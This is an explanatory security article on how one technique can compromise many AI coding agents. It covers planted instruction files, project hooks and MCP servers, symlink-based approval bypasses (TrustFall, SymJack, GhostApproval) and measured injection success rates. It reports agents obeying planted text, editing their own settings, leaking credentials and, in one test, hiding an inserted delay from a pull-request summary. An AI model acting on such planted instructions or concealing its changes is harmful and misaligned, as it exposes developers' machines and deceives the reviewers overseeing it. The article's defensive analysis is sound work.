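# Attacks that compromise many AI coding agents with one technique

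## How coding agents work and why one technique can reach many of them

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a task a developer describes in plain language. Well-known examples are Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI (Google). Most coding agents came out in 2025, and they spread fast. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 15 to 20 per cent of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had adopted one to some extent.

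Competing coding agents read the same kinds of file from a project, start the same kinds of helper program and ask the user similar questions. Many run on the developer's own machine, where they can reach the developer's passwords and keys. An attacker who finds a way to take over one agent may therefore be able to take over many, either because several products share the weakness or because many people run the same product in the same way.

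A coding agent is built around a loop, which Robbes and colleagues describe in four steps. The program sends the model the task. It checks the reply for a call to a tool, such as reading a file or running a command. It runs the tool, optionally after asking the user for permission. Then it adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model indicates that the task is finished. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls everything outside the model the harness. The harness is ordinary software, so it can read configuration files and start programs before the model produces any output.

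### An ordinary session

When a developer clones an unfamiliar repository (copies a project's files and their history from a site such as GitHub) and starts Claude Code in the new folder, the developer sees a prompt to confirm that they trust the folder. Their answer determines how much of the repository's own configuration takes effect. According to Anthropic, project rules that forbid an action or require the user's approval for it apply immediately. Rules that allow actions without approval apply only after the user accepts, as do most environment values (named values that programs read when they start). Other products set different limits. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex loads a project's hooks (automatic commands, explained below) only once the user trusts the project's configuration. In Snowflake's CoCo Desktop, the agent cannot even open the project's files until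 the user accepts.

Next the agent loads the project's instruction files, which are text files with guidance on how to work in the project, such as which conventions to follow and how to run the tests. The harness places their contents in the conversation, and the model reads them alongside the developer's messages. Claude Code's native format is CLAUDE.md. Many products share the AGENTS.md format, which Claude Code now also reads when a project has no CLAUDE.md. In October 2025 Robbes and colleagues counted roughly 110,000 CLAUDE.md files and 37,500 AGENTS.md files on GitHub.

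Agent settings are configuration files that control what an agent may do and which programs it starts. They can contain hooks, which are commands that the agent or editor runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Teams use hooks to block risky operations, supply extra context or automate approvals. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization*, hooks run on the developer's machine with the developer's own permissions.

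Configuration files can also name an MCP server, a helper program or service that gives an agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and servers now exist for databases, browsers, ticket systems and more. The agent starts local servers as processes on the machine. A working agent is therefore often a tree of processes, which *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes as the agent, its MCP servers, and the shells and browsers that those servers drive. The paper cites an analysis of 177,436 tools, which found that software development accounted for 90 per cent of MCP server downloads and that tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use. Claude Code asks the user a separate question about servers that a project declares, though some sessions skip it.

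Developers can also install hooks, MCP servers and instructions together as a plugin, which is a package for a coding agent. A skill is a single set of instructions that comes in a plugin or that a developer installs separately.

The developer then types a request. The model reads code, proposes edits and requests commands, and for some of these actions the harness displays an approval prompt, where the user allows or refuses a single action. The number of prompts depends on the mode. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent may read the project and run a fixed set of read-only commands, but it needs the user's consent for edits and other commands. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in Microsoft's VS Code editor. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions instead of the user and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, so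 a developer who changes no settings may see few approval prompts. Many applications have neither safeguard. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), which looked well beyond coding agents, found that 62.8 per cent of the applications it studied ran an enabled tool on the model's request alone.

The user can also turn on a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and network addresses that an agent's commands can reach. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which makes it stronger than an approval prompt. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the project folder, but a shell command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can. The sandbox covers the commands the model runs, but according to the security company Adversa AI, MCP servers start outside it with the user's full privileges.

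Developers also run agents in build pipelines, the automated services that test and publish code. These pipelines often hold secrets and run with nobody present to answer questions. The agents run in a non-interactive mode that shows no trust prompt.

### Persuading the model, or going round it

A hostile repository can attack a coding agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because the developer's request, the project's instruction files and a stranger's bug report all reach the model as text in one conversation. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces the problem to this mixing of instructions with data. Instruction files are a convenient place to plant such text because developers want the agent to follow them.

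*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight widely used coding agents in the laboratory, leaving the agents unnamed while the vendors dealt with the reports. All eight read instruction files from the project folder, and seven added the contents to the conversation without notifying the user. By combining planted text with other flaws, the researchers got five agents to run arbitrary commands and four to send out private data, in both cases without the user's approval. These counts apply to 2025 versions, and the products have changed a good deal since then.

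Planted text can still fail to compromise an agent. The model may ignore it, a classifier may block the resulting action, and the same text may work in one session and fail in the next.

That uncertainty does not apply if the repository gets the harness to start a program. Anthropic describes hooks, for example, as running at fixed points in a session rather than at the model's discretion, so even a model that recognised every injection could not stop them.

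Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) gives two examples from the company's own tests. Codex fingerprinted each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user had reviewed that exact definition. It did not require this review for local MCP servers, which are also programs that the agent starts. Once the tester had accepted the trust prompt, Codex launched a server that the repository had declared, before anyone had typed a request. In Claude Code, the testers used an environment variable in the project's settings to make its start-up routine run the repository's copy of an ordinary tool, which required neither a hook nor a server. Neither test required the model to reply or the user to approve a command.

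Datadog is developing a product that detects this kind of problem, so it has an interest in the finding, but its tests are specific enough for the vendors to check. A stronger objection is that in both tests the user had agreed to trust the folder, and both vendors tell users to open only repositories they trust. Datadog Security Labs replies that whether to trust a repository is nearly impossible to judge, because a reviewer has to find every place where a project can start a program and an attacker needs only one. Real attackers have relied on the same gap without using a language model. In a campaign known as Contagious Interview, which Microsoft described, fake recruiters talked developers into cloning and trusting malicious projects, and VS Code then ran a task that the project had defined.

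An attacker can also plant text that persuades the model to change the agent's settings. The new settings can then start a program in every later session without the attacker having to persuade the model again. For this reason, Maloyan and Namiot class changes to settings as persistent attacks.

### What an attacker gains

An attacker who compromises a developer's machine can usually act through the developer's account. The source code is the obvious target because the agent already has it open.

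Credentials come next. These are passwords, and the keys and tokens that let programs log in to cloud services, databases and code hosts. Ordinary file protection protects them only partly. Claude Code stores its own keys in the Keychain on macOS, and on Linux in a file that only the user's account can read. This keeps out other people who use the machine, but a hook or local MCP server runs as the same user.

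The third gain is the right to publish software to others. Agents routinely commit changes and open pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project), so the machines they run on often hold the credentials to do both. A maintainer's laptop or a build pipeline may also hold the right to release a package that strangers install, and an attacker who steals that right can turn one compromise into many. Vendors can limit this access. In the cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, for example, the virtual machine where the agent works never receives the developer's GitHub credential, only a short-lived substitute limited to that session. An ordinary laptop has no such separation by default.

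### How one technique reaches a fleet

Here, "fleet" means all the coding agents that one technique could reach. A fleet may include different companies' products or many installations of one product, such as the two hundred copies that a mid-sized company has given its engineers. A technique can reach a fleet by three routes.

Coding agents may share parts of their design. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, in releases from July 2026. Nine supported skills in the common file format and eight supported MCP. Codex had copied Claude Code's names for hook events word for word and included an importer for Claude Code's sessions and settings. OpenHands, an open-source agent, could read Claude Code's plugin format. A shared format does not prove a shared flaw. For example, Codex and Claude Code have similar hooks, but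 only Codex asks for a review of each one. A common format does let an attacker write one malicious file that several products will at least try to load, though whether the attack then succeeds depends on each product's checks.

Machines may share settings, updates or libraries, so one technique can reach many of them. A team can commit its agent settings to the repository so that everyone who clones it gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. An organisation can also use managed settings, which it sets centrally and which users or projects cannot override. Software updates can reach many machines too. Anthropic says Claude Code follows the newest release by default, with an alternative channel that runs about a week behind and skips versions with major regressions. The same Claude Code hook events fire in the terminal, in editors, in the desktop app and in the cloud, so an attacker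 has little to adapt between them. Shared libraries can also carry a flaw between companies. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, 81.1 per cent of the programs used one of the official MCP development kits.

An attack can also spread when an infected agent writes to repositories that other people open. A self-copying payload is malicious content that causes an infected agent or machine to write the same content into further repositories or agents. The next developer to clone the project starts the session described above, with the same prompts, and the projects that developer can publish to become the next targets. Because the payload spreads itself, the attacker may need access to only one machine that can write to a busy repository.

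### Twenty compromises or two hundred

Sharing can change the odds without changing the average number of compromises. Suppose a technique has a 10 per cent chance of success against each of 200 agents. If the agents fail independently, so that one compromise doesn't make another more or less likely, the expected number of compromises is 200 × 0.1 = 20. The standard deviation is the square root of 200 × 0.1 × 0.9, a little over 4, so the attacker will nearly always compromise between 10 and 30 agents. The chance of compromising none is 0.9 to the power of 200, less than one in a billion.

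If all 200 instead share one configuration, with a 10 per cent chance that it admits the technique, the attacker gets all 200 one time in ten and none the rest of the time. The average is still 20, but the standard deviation rises to 60.

Real fleets fall somewhere between these two cases. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures and p is the chance that the attack succeeds on each agent, the variance of the number compromised among n agents is n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Because ρ is multiplied by n − 1, even a small correlation greatly increases the variance in a large fleet. With ρ at only 0.1, the standard deviation for the 200 agents is about 19. The kind of attack affects ρ. Planted text that works only if the model follows it can fail in one session and work in the next, even on identical machines. A project setting that starts a program will tend to work on every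 machine with the same version and configuration, or on none.

A uniform fleet is safer when a single foothold is enough to cause the harm, such as one stolen key that opens the company's whole cloud account. An attacker is almost certain to get that foothold in the independent fleet but has only a one in ten chance in the uniform one. Uniformity hurts most where an organisation could cope with 20 compromised machines but not 200 on the same morning. It also helps the attacker prepare. The 10 per cent reflects the defender's uncertainty, and an attacker who can install the same product with the same settings can test techniques privately until one works, then use it on everybody. Uniformity also helps defenders, since a single update or change to managed settings can fix the weakness on all 200 machines.

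## Planted instruction files and how often agents obey them

Planted text works only if the model reads it and then acts on it. The harness loads an instruction file whatever the user has asked for, so the model reads any text planted there. Researchers have measured how often models act on planted text several times since 2025, with results from zero to over 90 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they planted, where they planted it and what they counted as success.

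### One file, many readers

In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security described an attack on GitHub Copilot and Cursor that it called the Rules File Backdoor. Both products let a project supply a rules file, an early kind of instruction file. According to Lee and colleagues, the products automatically inserted the file's text into every request they sent to the model, so anyone who could add a malicious rules file to a project could influence every exchange.

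Vendors were then still using their own file names, but they soon began to adopt a shared format. It grew out of work at the code-search company Sourcegraph, according to the software company Tessl. Codex, Gemini CLI and others switched to the name AGENTS.md in late June 2025, according to the research firm AIMultiple, which also says that OpenAI announced on 16 July that it would formalise the guidelines with Sourcegraph and Google. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after the format. More than 30 agents read it, including Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI, according to Morph's *What AGENTS.md Does*.

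The AGENTS.md format is loose by design. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, notes that it has no mandatory sections or fixed schema. That makes malicious files hard to filter out, because they look much like good ones, which are also full of instructions to run things. Projects can also put AGENTS.md files in subfolders, where the file nearest the code takes precedence, so a reviewer who reads only the top-level file may miss the one the agent follows.

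Agents also give this text more authority than they give an ordinary file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes the instructions as trusted context by design. Lee and colleagues class a malicious rules file as direct prompt injection, the same category as an attacker typing into the user's message box, whereas text in a web page or a source file counts as indirect. Some researchers train models to separate instructions from data, which may help against a hostile web page, but agents already treat an instruction file as instructions. Skills have the same problem. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 public skills and found critical security issues in 13.4 per cent, as cited by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*.

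The instruction file doesn't have to come with the repository. In a laboratory scenario, NVIDIA's red team (staff who attack systems to test them) wrote a malicious code library that checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, created an AGENTS.md there. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and left the change out of its pull request summary. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library. The attacker could indeed already run code in Codex's workspace, but the planted file also got Codex to write the attacker's change into the project and hide it from the reviewer.

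Lee and colleagues (2025) compared how planted text could reach eight unnamed agents through project instruction files, ordinary project files, web content, and the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply. Tool descriptions were as dependable as instruction files. Once the server was installed, they could carry planted text into the conversation in all eight agents with no further action from the user. Ordinary files were less dependable. Three agents automatically included whatever file the user had open, while the other five needed a further step, such as the user approving a read. Three agents always sent the model a listing of the project's folders, so even a file's name could carry an instruction.

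Lee and colleagues mapped possible attack routes but gave no success rates. They also concede that an attacker who controls the whole project already has a strong position, since a hostile codebase can cause harm in older ways. Some vendors dismissed the study's reports, saying the behaviour was intended.

### What AIShellJack measured in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how often attacks through instruction files succeed, and one of the oldest. The researchers built a test system called AIShellJack and ran it against Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They wrote 314 malicious requests in plain language, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and inserted them one at a time into rules files from a popular online collection.

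In each test, the researchers opened a real open-source project and asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules. The agent had three minutes, and the system logged every command. Both products ran with their approval prompts switched off. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command matching the planted request, even if the command did not finish the job. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 339 results by hand and found that 89.6 per cent of the successful attacks had carried out the whole malicious action.

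When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9 and 84.1 per cent of the requests succeeded, depending on the project. On one of the five projects, the researchers also varied the product and the model. The lowest result there was 41.1 per cent, from Gemini 2.5 Pro in GitHub Copilot, and it is the low end of the "41 to 84 per cent" range that later papers quote. In Cursor, Gemini obeyed more than 70 per cent of the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet obeyed 52.2 per cent in Copilot and 69.1 per cent in Cursor. Gemini was therefore less obedient than Claude in Copilot but more obedient in Cursor, so these rates describe a model and a product together and can't be used to rank the models alone.

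Maloyan and Namiot misreport the range in their survey, giving 84 per cent for data theft and 41 per cent for persistence (keeping access to the machine). The averages in the original study are 55.6 per cent for data theft and 62.7 per cent for persistence.

Liu and colleagues also varied the text around 20 of the requests. The developer's task made little difference, with 15 to 19 of the 20 attacks succeeding whether the agent was refactoring code or rewriting documentation. The attacker's framing of the planted request had a much larger effect. Two alternative framings succeeded 17 and 19 times out of 20, while two others succeeded once and not at all.

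Most of the planted requests described a goal and left the agent to work out the commands. When asked to look for cloud credentials, Cursor first searched the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the users' home folders. A coding agent can adapt the same planted text to each machine in a fleet, whereas a conventional malicious script may break on a machine that is laid out differently from the one its author expected.

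The percentages are out of date because they were measured on Cursor 1.2.2, Copilot in VS Code 1.102 and models from mid-2025, all of which the vendors have since replaced.

### The task changes the odds

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, kept the attacker's material fixed and tested how much the user's ordinary choices affect the outcome. They poisoned 20 real repositories in four programming languages and ran Codex 1,920 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, covering every combination of four tasks, four ways of wording the request and three sets of installed skills and rules. Codex could do anything without asking for permission. An attack succeeded if a planted secret reached a server that the researchers controlled. The malicious code was in build and test files, so the study did not test instruction files.

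The attack succeeded in 45.5 per cent of runs when the user asked Codex to run the project's tests, 24.9 per cent when the user asked it to install and build the project, 14.8 per cent for adding a feature, and 8.6 per cent for fixing a bug. Some of this is expected, because running the tests runs the poisoned test file, and the same code would have run if a developer had run the tests by hand.

But exposure does not explain all of the difference. In runs where the agent had read the poisoned file, the attack succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time during testing and 26.4 per cent during set-up. The agent warned the user in 11.3 per cent of those test runs and 35.7 per cent of those set-up runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent treats build configuration as something to inspect and test code as something to execute. This fits the figures, but the paper illustrates it with only one matched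 pair of runs.

The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, underspecified requests cut the odds of a successful attack by 29 per cent, apparently because the agent did less work. In one firmware project it made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the poisoned tests. The success rate was slightly higher with sloppy, typo-ridden requests, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

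When the researchers added explicit security rules, Codex warned the user more often, but the number of successful attacks did not clearly fall. The warnings often came after the malicious code had run.

In AIShellJack, changing the task barely mattered. The two results are compatible, even allowing for the different products and models. A poisoned test file has no effect until a task leads the agent to it, whereas an instruction file is in the conversation from the start. An attacker who can't predict the victim's next request therefore has good reason to prefer the instruction file.

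### A planted file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security, which monitors coding agents for its customers, reported an instruction file used in a real attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Forever's software had stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the install instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the user's Downloads folder. The file was written for Codex and disguised as dull engineering guidelines.

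Nobody knew how the file got there. Forever's explanation is that a website put it there, since common browsers save downloads to that folder without asking. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration of such a download with a harmless file. The file and the attempted installation were real, and the file plausibly came from a website, but that is unconfirmed in this case.

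Two checks that might have stopped the attack did not apply. Operating systems ask for approval before running a program from the internet, but an AGENTS.md is only text. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder the user trusts, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. That trust also covers files that arrive later, so it is poorly suited to a folder that receives files from strangers.

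Weizman and Samet then reproduced the attack by opening Codex in the folder and giving it an arbitrary task. In more than 90 per cent of attempts, Codex added an entry to its own settings and installed the package named in the file before starting on the task. Most of the attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The planted document's length, 13 kilobytes, seems to have helped the attacker, since Codex refused a short request to install a package.

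The settings change did more lasting damage than the installation. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) explains that Codex registered the attacker's program as a server in its machine-wide settings file. Codex loads that file in every session, whichever folder the user opens, and starts the servers it lists. Deleting the AGENTS.md or being careful about the next project would not have undone this, because the entry was now in the user's own settings.

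Claude Code was harder to fool, and the attack on it took place only in the lab. Weizman and Samet wrote their own CLAUDE.md, loosely modelled on the attacker's file, to get the agent to save a small settings change rather than install anything. They passed the change off as a company's internal gateway, but it sent Claude Code's requests to a server they controlled instead of to Anthropic. Each request carries the token that keeps the user logged in, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account.

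Help Net Security says that Claude Code made the settings change about half the time, even though it normally asks a person to approve such changes and often refuses suspicious ones. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the attacker's server could pose as the model and tell the agent to run commands with its sandbox off. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers ran code in the original session. Press accounts differ on what "half" refers to. Mynavi News applies it to running remote code, and Clubic to the entire chain. Help Net Security's version fits best with the separate, lower figure for running code at once.

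Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is doing what its makers intended. This seems too generous to the vendors. A harness could block the model from editing machine-wide settings, or require a person's consent in every agent mode. Neither change would stop agents from reading instruction files.

About half of Forever's customers are exposed because they run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code from there. Forever sells protection against this kind of attack, so the share among other users could well be different.

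### Reading the percentages

| Measurement | Product and planted material | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, rules file | Agent ran a command matching the request | 41–84% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Codex, build and test files | A secret reached the researchers' server | 8.6–45.5%, by task |
| Forever Security, via Help Net Security, 2026 | Codex, AGENTS.md | Agent ran the package or its stand-in | Over 90% |
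| Forever Security, via Help Net Security, 2026 | Claude Code, CLAUDE.md | Agent redirected its own model traffic | About 50% |

The last two rows alone don't establish that Claude Code is more resistant, because Forever used different files with different aims, one written by a criminal and the other by researchers, and Help Net Security doesn't report the number of trials, the model versions or the permission modes. In a smaller comparison with the same poisoned repositories, Zhu and colleagues found Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 more resistant than Codex with either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. This gives the order some independent support, but the size of the gap remains unknown.

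A low success rate for one fixed text is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because attackers can revise the text. In AIShellJack, the worst framing succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts and the best in 19 of 20, and a determined attacker would find the better one by trying both. When researchers report only their best attempt, the result shows what a skilled attacker can achieve, which may be far higher than the success rate of an average planted file.

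Text written to attack one model can still work on newer ones. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published an attack called Friendly Fire, which hid its request in a README, the introductory file that almost every project has. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote the text for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that it worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, across Claude Code and Codex. In some runs the newer models noticed that something was wrong with the program and ran it anyway. The institute showed that the attack transfers between models but did not establish how often it works. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes separate research in which agents sent out sensitive data in up to 85 per cent of cases, so a project is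 not safe just because it has no instruction file.

The percentages can also mean two different things. Suppose a planted file has a 10 per cent success rate and a developer starts 20 sessions with it in place. If each session is independent, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If instead one file in ten always works and the other nine never do, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many sessions there are. AIShellJack ran each test once, so its results cannot distinguish between the two. Forever repeated its attack on Codex and it succeeded nearly every time, which suggests that the file would have worked on most machines where someone opened Codex with the file in place.

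None of these rates measures how often agents encounter planted text. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that gives limited evidence. Researchers collected 8,265 of the text files that websites publish for language models to read, and found 120 that pointed to software packages or domain names nobody had registered. They claimed a handful of the names and put up packages that only reported back when a machine ran them. A Fortune 500 company's machine responded within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed. The records showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. The responses came from real corporate networks, but a success rate can't be calculated because there is no count of the agents that read the files and did nothing.

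Permissions may matter most. Both Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues let the agent act without asking for approval, and Backslash Security found that Codex's non-interactive mode also runs an injected command without consulting the user. Where a person must approve each command, the attacker has to get past both the person and the model, so attacks should succeed less often, though it is unclear by how much. Some attacks don't need that approval. In a variant of AIShellJack, Liu and colleagues planted text asking the agent to write the malicious command into the project's source code. The agent did so in 277 of 314 tests, and the command would run the next time the developer ran the program.

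## TrustFall, SymJack and GhostApproval: consent prompts that hide what will happen

Asking a person before a coding agent acts helps only if the prompt describes the action accurately. In three 2026 studies, security researchers built projects that could take over a developer's machine with the developer's apparent consent. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May) examined the trust prompt, while its *SymJack* (later in May) and Wiz's *GhostApproval* (July) examined approval prompts. Together, the studies cover products from nine companies. All three are laboratory demonstrations, and The Hacker News reported no sign of GhostApproval in real attacks.

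### A server that started before the user answered

In July 2025 the security company Check Point told Anthropic that a project's hooks ran as soon as the user accepted Claude Code's trust prompt. The prompt mentioned executing files "with your permission", so the researchers expected to be asked again before any command ran. According to *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, which said that commands in a project's MCP configuration might run.

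The two researchers then looked for a way to run a command without any consent. They found that a project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers. Claude Code acted on that approval at startup, before the user answered the trust prompt. In the test, a calculator opened on top of the unanswered prompt.

This flaw is CVE-2025-59536 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Claude Code showed the trust prompt but did not wait for the answer. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists 1.0.111 as the first fixed version, which most users received automatically.

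Anthropic has had to correct that order more than once. Donenfeld and Vanunu also found that Claude Code sent requests to its model before the user had answered the trust prompt. The project could choose the address these requests went to, and each one included the user's API key (the credential for the model service). Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by delaying all such requests until the user accepts. In February 2026 it fixed two more kinds of project-defined command that could run without the user accepting the trust prompt. It seems that Anthropic had to connect each feature that could start a program to the trust check separately, and missed some.

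### What four trust prompts disclosed

After the 2025 fix, a project's servers did not start until the user accepted the trust prompt, but the project could still approve them in advance. Rony Utevsky of Adversa AI tested this in TrustFall. When he accepted the prompt, Claude Code immediately started the server the project had declared, without any action by the model.

Utevsky found the same behaviour in three other command-line tools: Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four tools preselected the answer that trusts the folder, so the user only had to press Enter to accept it. The demonstration project included a configuration file for each tool, so one repository worked against all four.

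The prompts varied in how much they disclosed. Gemini CLI warned that the project had MCP servers and listed them by name, while Cursor CLI warned about them without listing them. Copilot CLI asked only whether to trust the folder. Claude Code asked "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and added that it would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Adversa AI objects to the word "here" because a server running with the user's permissions can also read login keys and other projects elsewhere on the disk.

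Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that the project's MCP configuration could execute code, and it let the user trust the folder with the MCP servers switched off. This wording closely resembles the warning Anthropic wrote after Check Point's first report. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought that warning would make it much harder to talk a user into starting a malicious project. If the two warnings are the same, Anthropic later removed a safeguard it had added in response to an attack.

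Even Gemini CLI's list offers limited help, because the attacker chooses the server's name. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* gives the example "linter", a common kind of code checker. A user who sees that name learns that something will start but not what it will do.

The result for Cursor is also less clear than TrustFall suggests. Three weeks later, in SymJack, Adversa AI described Cursor CLI as the only tool it tested that requires the user's approval before accepting a project's servers. Cursor may have changed the product between the two reports, or Adversa AI may have counted the warning in the trust prompt as that approval. Cursor therefore probably protected its users better than Copilot did, though perhaps only by requiring one more click.

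If a project's settings tried to switch off approval prompts altogether, Claude Code showed a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. It showed no second warning for a setting that approved the project's servers, even though a server starts without any action by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings work on different surfaces, and that the red warning was an extra layer of defence, not evidence that one was missing elsewhere.

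According to HostTracker, Claude Code now shows a separate prompt the first time it encounters each project server and saves the answer. This stops TrustFall only if a project's own settings can no longer approve its servers, because the attack used those settings to avoid a separate prompt. Organisations can block such self-approval with managed settings, but Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's technology chief, told Help Net Security that he had rarely seen companies do so.

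Nobody sees a prompt in a build pipeline. Anthropic's official tool for running Claude Code in GitHub's pipelines approved project servers automatically, so a stranger's pull request could start a server if the pipeline ran Claude Code on that request. Adversa AI tried this on its own repository and received the pipeline's environment values, including a secret planted for the test. In SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis*, Polyakov said that developers of widely used tools are a realistic target.

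### When the prompt names the wrong file

SymJack and GhostApproval both use symbolic links, or symlinks, which are file names that point to other files. A program that writes to a symlink changes the file it points to, which may be outside the project. Git stores symlinks with a project's other files, so cloning the project on macOS or Linux recreates them. Windows creates them only for administrators or when a developer setting is on. Attackers have used symlinks to misdirect programs for decades.

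In SymJack, a project's instruction file leads the agent to request what looks like a routine file copy, but the destination is a link to the agent's own settings. When the user approves the copy, the operating system follows the link and writes the attacker's MCP server definition into the settings. The next time the user launches the agent, it starts this server. A careful user could have found TrustFall's malicious settings by reading them before opening the project, but SymJack's settings files are empty until the user approves the copy.

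Several checks stood in the way, and each looked at something other than the file that would change.

| Check | What it examined | Why the write got through |
|---|---|---|
| Trust prompt | The folder as a whole | It covered the session, not the later copy |
| Warnings in the agent's own file tools | The path as written | A copy made through the shell never reached them |
| Approval prompt | The text of the command | It displayed the link's name, not the target |
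| The model | The names of the files | It requested the copy without reading the contents |
| Loading of settings at the next start | The changed settings | Project settings could still switch on servers |

Only the last check dealt with the effect of the copy, and by then the harness could not distinguish the attacker's settings from the user's.

Adversa AI traces the result to four design choices that the six products shared. Each product automatically loaded the project's instruction file and trusted it. Each gave the model a shell, which bypassed the warnings built into the product's own file-writing tools. Each based its approval prompt on the literal command rather than on what the command would change. When launched, each also started the MCP servers listed in its settings.

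The attack needs all four, so a vendor could stop it by changing any one. Developers would lose useful features if a vendor removed instruction files, the shell or automatic servers, but they would lose nothing if the prompt named the real destination. The products differed slightly. Cursor CLI asked about project servers, so Adversa AI's demonstration there had to overwrite the user's machine-wide settings instead. Copilot CLI warned about links that led out of the project but did not show where they led.

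SymJack also depends on the model following the planted request. The demonstrations show that all six products could fail in this way, but Adversa AI gives no success rate.

### Approval after the event

Wiz's researchers used links inside a project that pointed to files outside it. Those files control who can log in to the machine or which commands run when a terminal opens. The instructions for the agent were in an ordinary README file, so the user only had to ask the agent to set up the project or follow the README. Wiz tested Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf, and all six wrote to the wrong file.

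Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked for permission before changing the file, but displayed the link's name instead of the file it pointed to. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before the user could answer, then offered to undo the change. By then, an attacker's login key could already be in place. Augment wrote the file without a prompt. It also read a file of mock cloud credentials outside the project and revealed in the chat that the file contained a key.

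In some tests, the model identified where the link led. Claude Code's reasoning described the file as "a symbolic link to the Claude settings file", but the prompt asked only about an edit to the project file. Amazon Q's model also identified the link but wrote to it anyway. Wiz attributes a similar remark about a shell configuration file to both Claude Code and Augment in nearly the same words, so that remark is weaker evidence about either one. The Hacker News attributes the mismatch to these agents building the prompt from the path they receive. Users see what the model identified only if the vendor designs the prompt to include it.

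Adversa AI and Wiz found the problem independently, and Cursor's advisory also credits Cato AI Labs, another security research group. Since several teams got an old trick to work on several new products, the likely cause is a design practice that those products share and that other agents probably follow too.

### Vendor responses and fixes

The vendors disagreed about whether the behaviour was a flaw, and two of them treated the two reports differently.

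| Company | SymJack, reported by Adversa AI | GhostApproval, reported by Wiz |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code: rejected the report as out of scope; changed some prompts in 2.1.129 | Claude Code: rejected the report as outside its threat model; versions from 2.1.173 warn about links to sensitive files |
| Google | Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI: declined | Antigravity: released a fix on 22 May 2026 |
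| Cursor | Cursor CLI: declined as a duplicate of an earlier report | Cursor: released a fix in 3.0 on 5 June 2026 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| OpenAI | Codex CLI: declined | Not in the study |
| GitHub | Copilot CLI: no reply by 27 May 2026 | Not in the study |
| xAI | Grok Build: no reply by 27 May 2026 | Not in the study |
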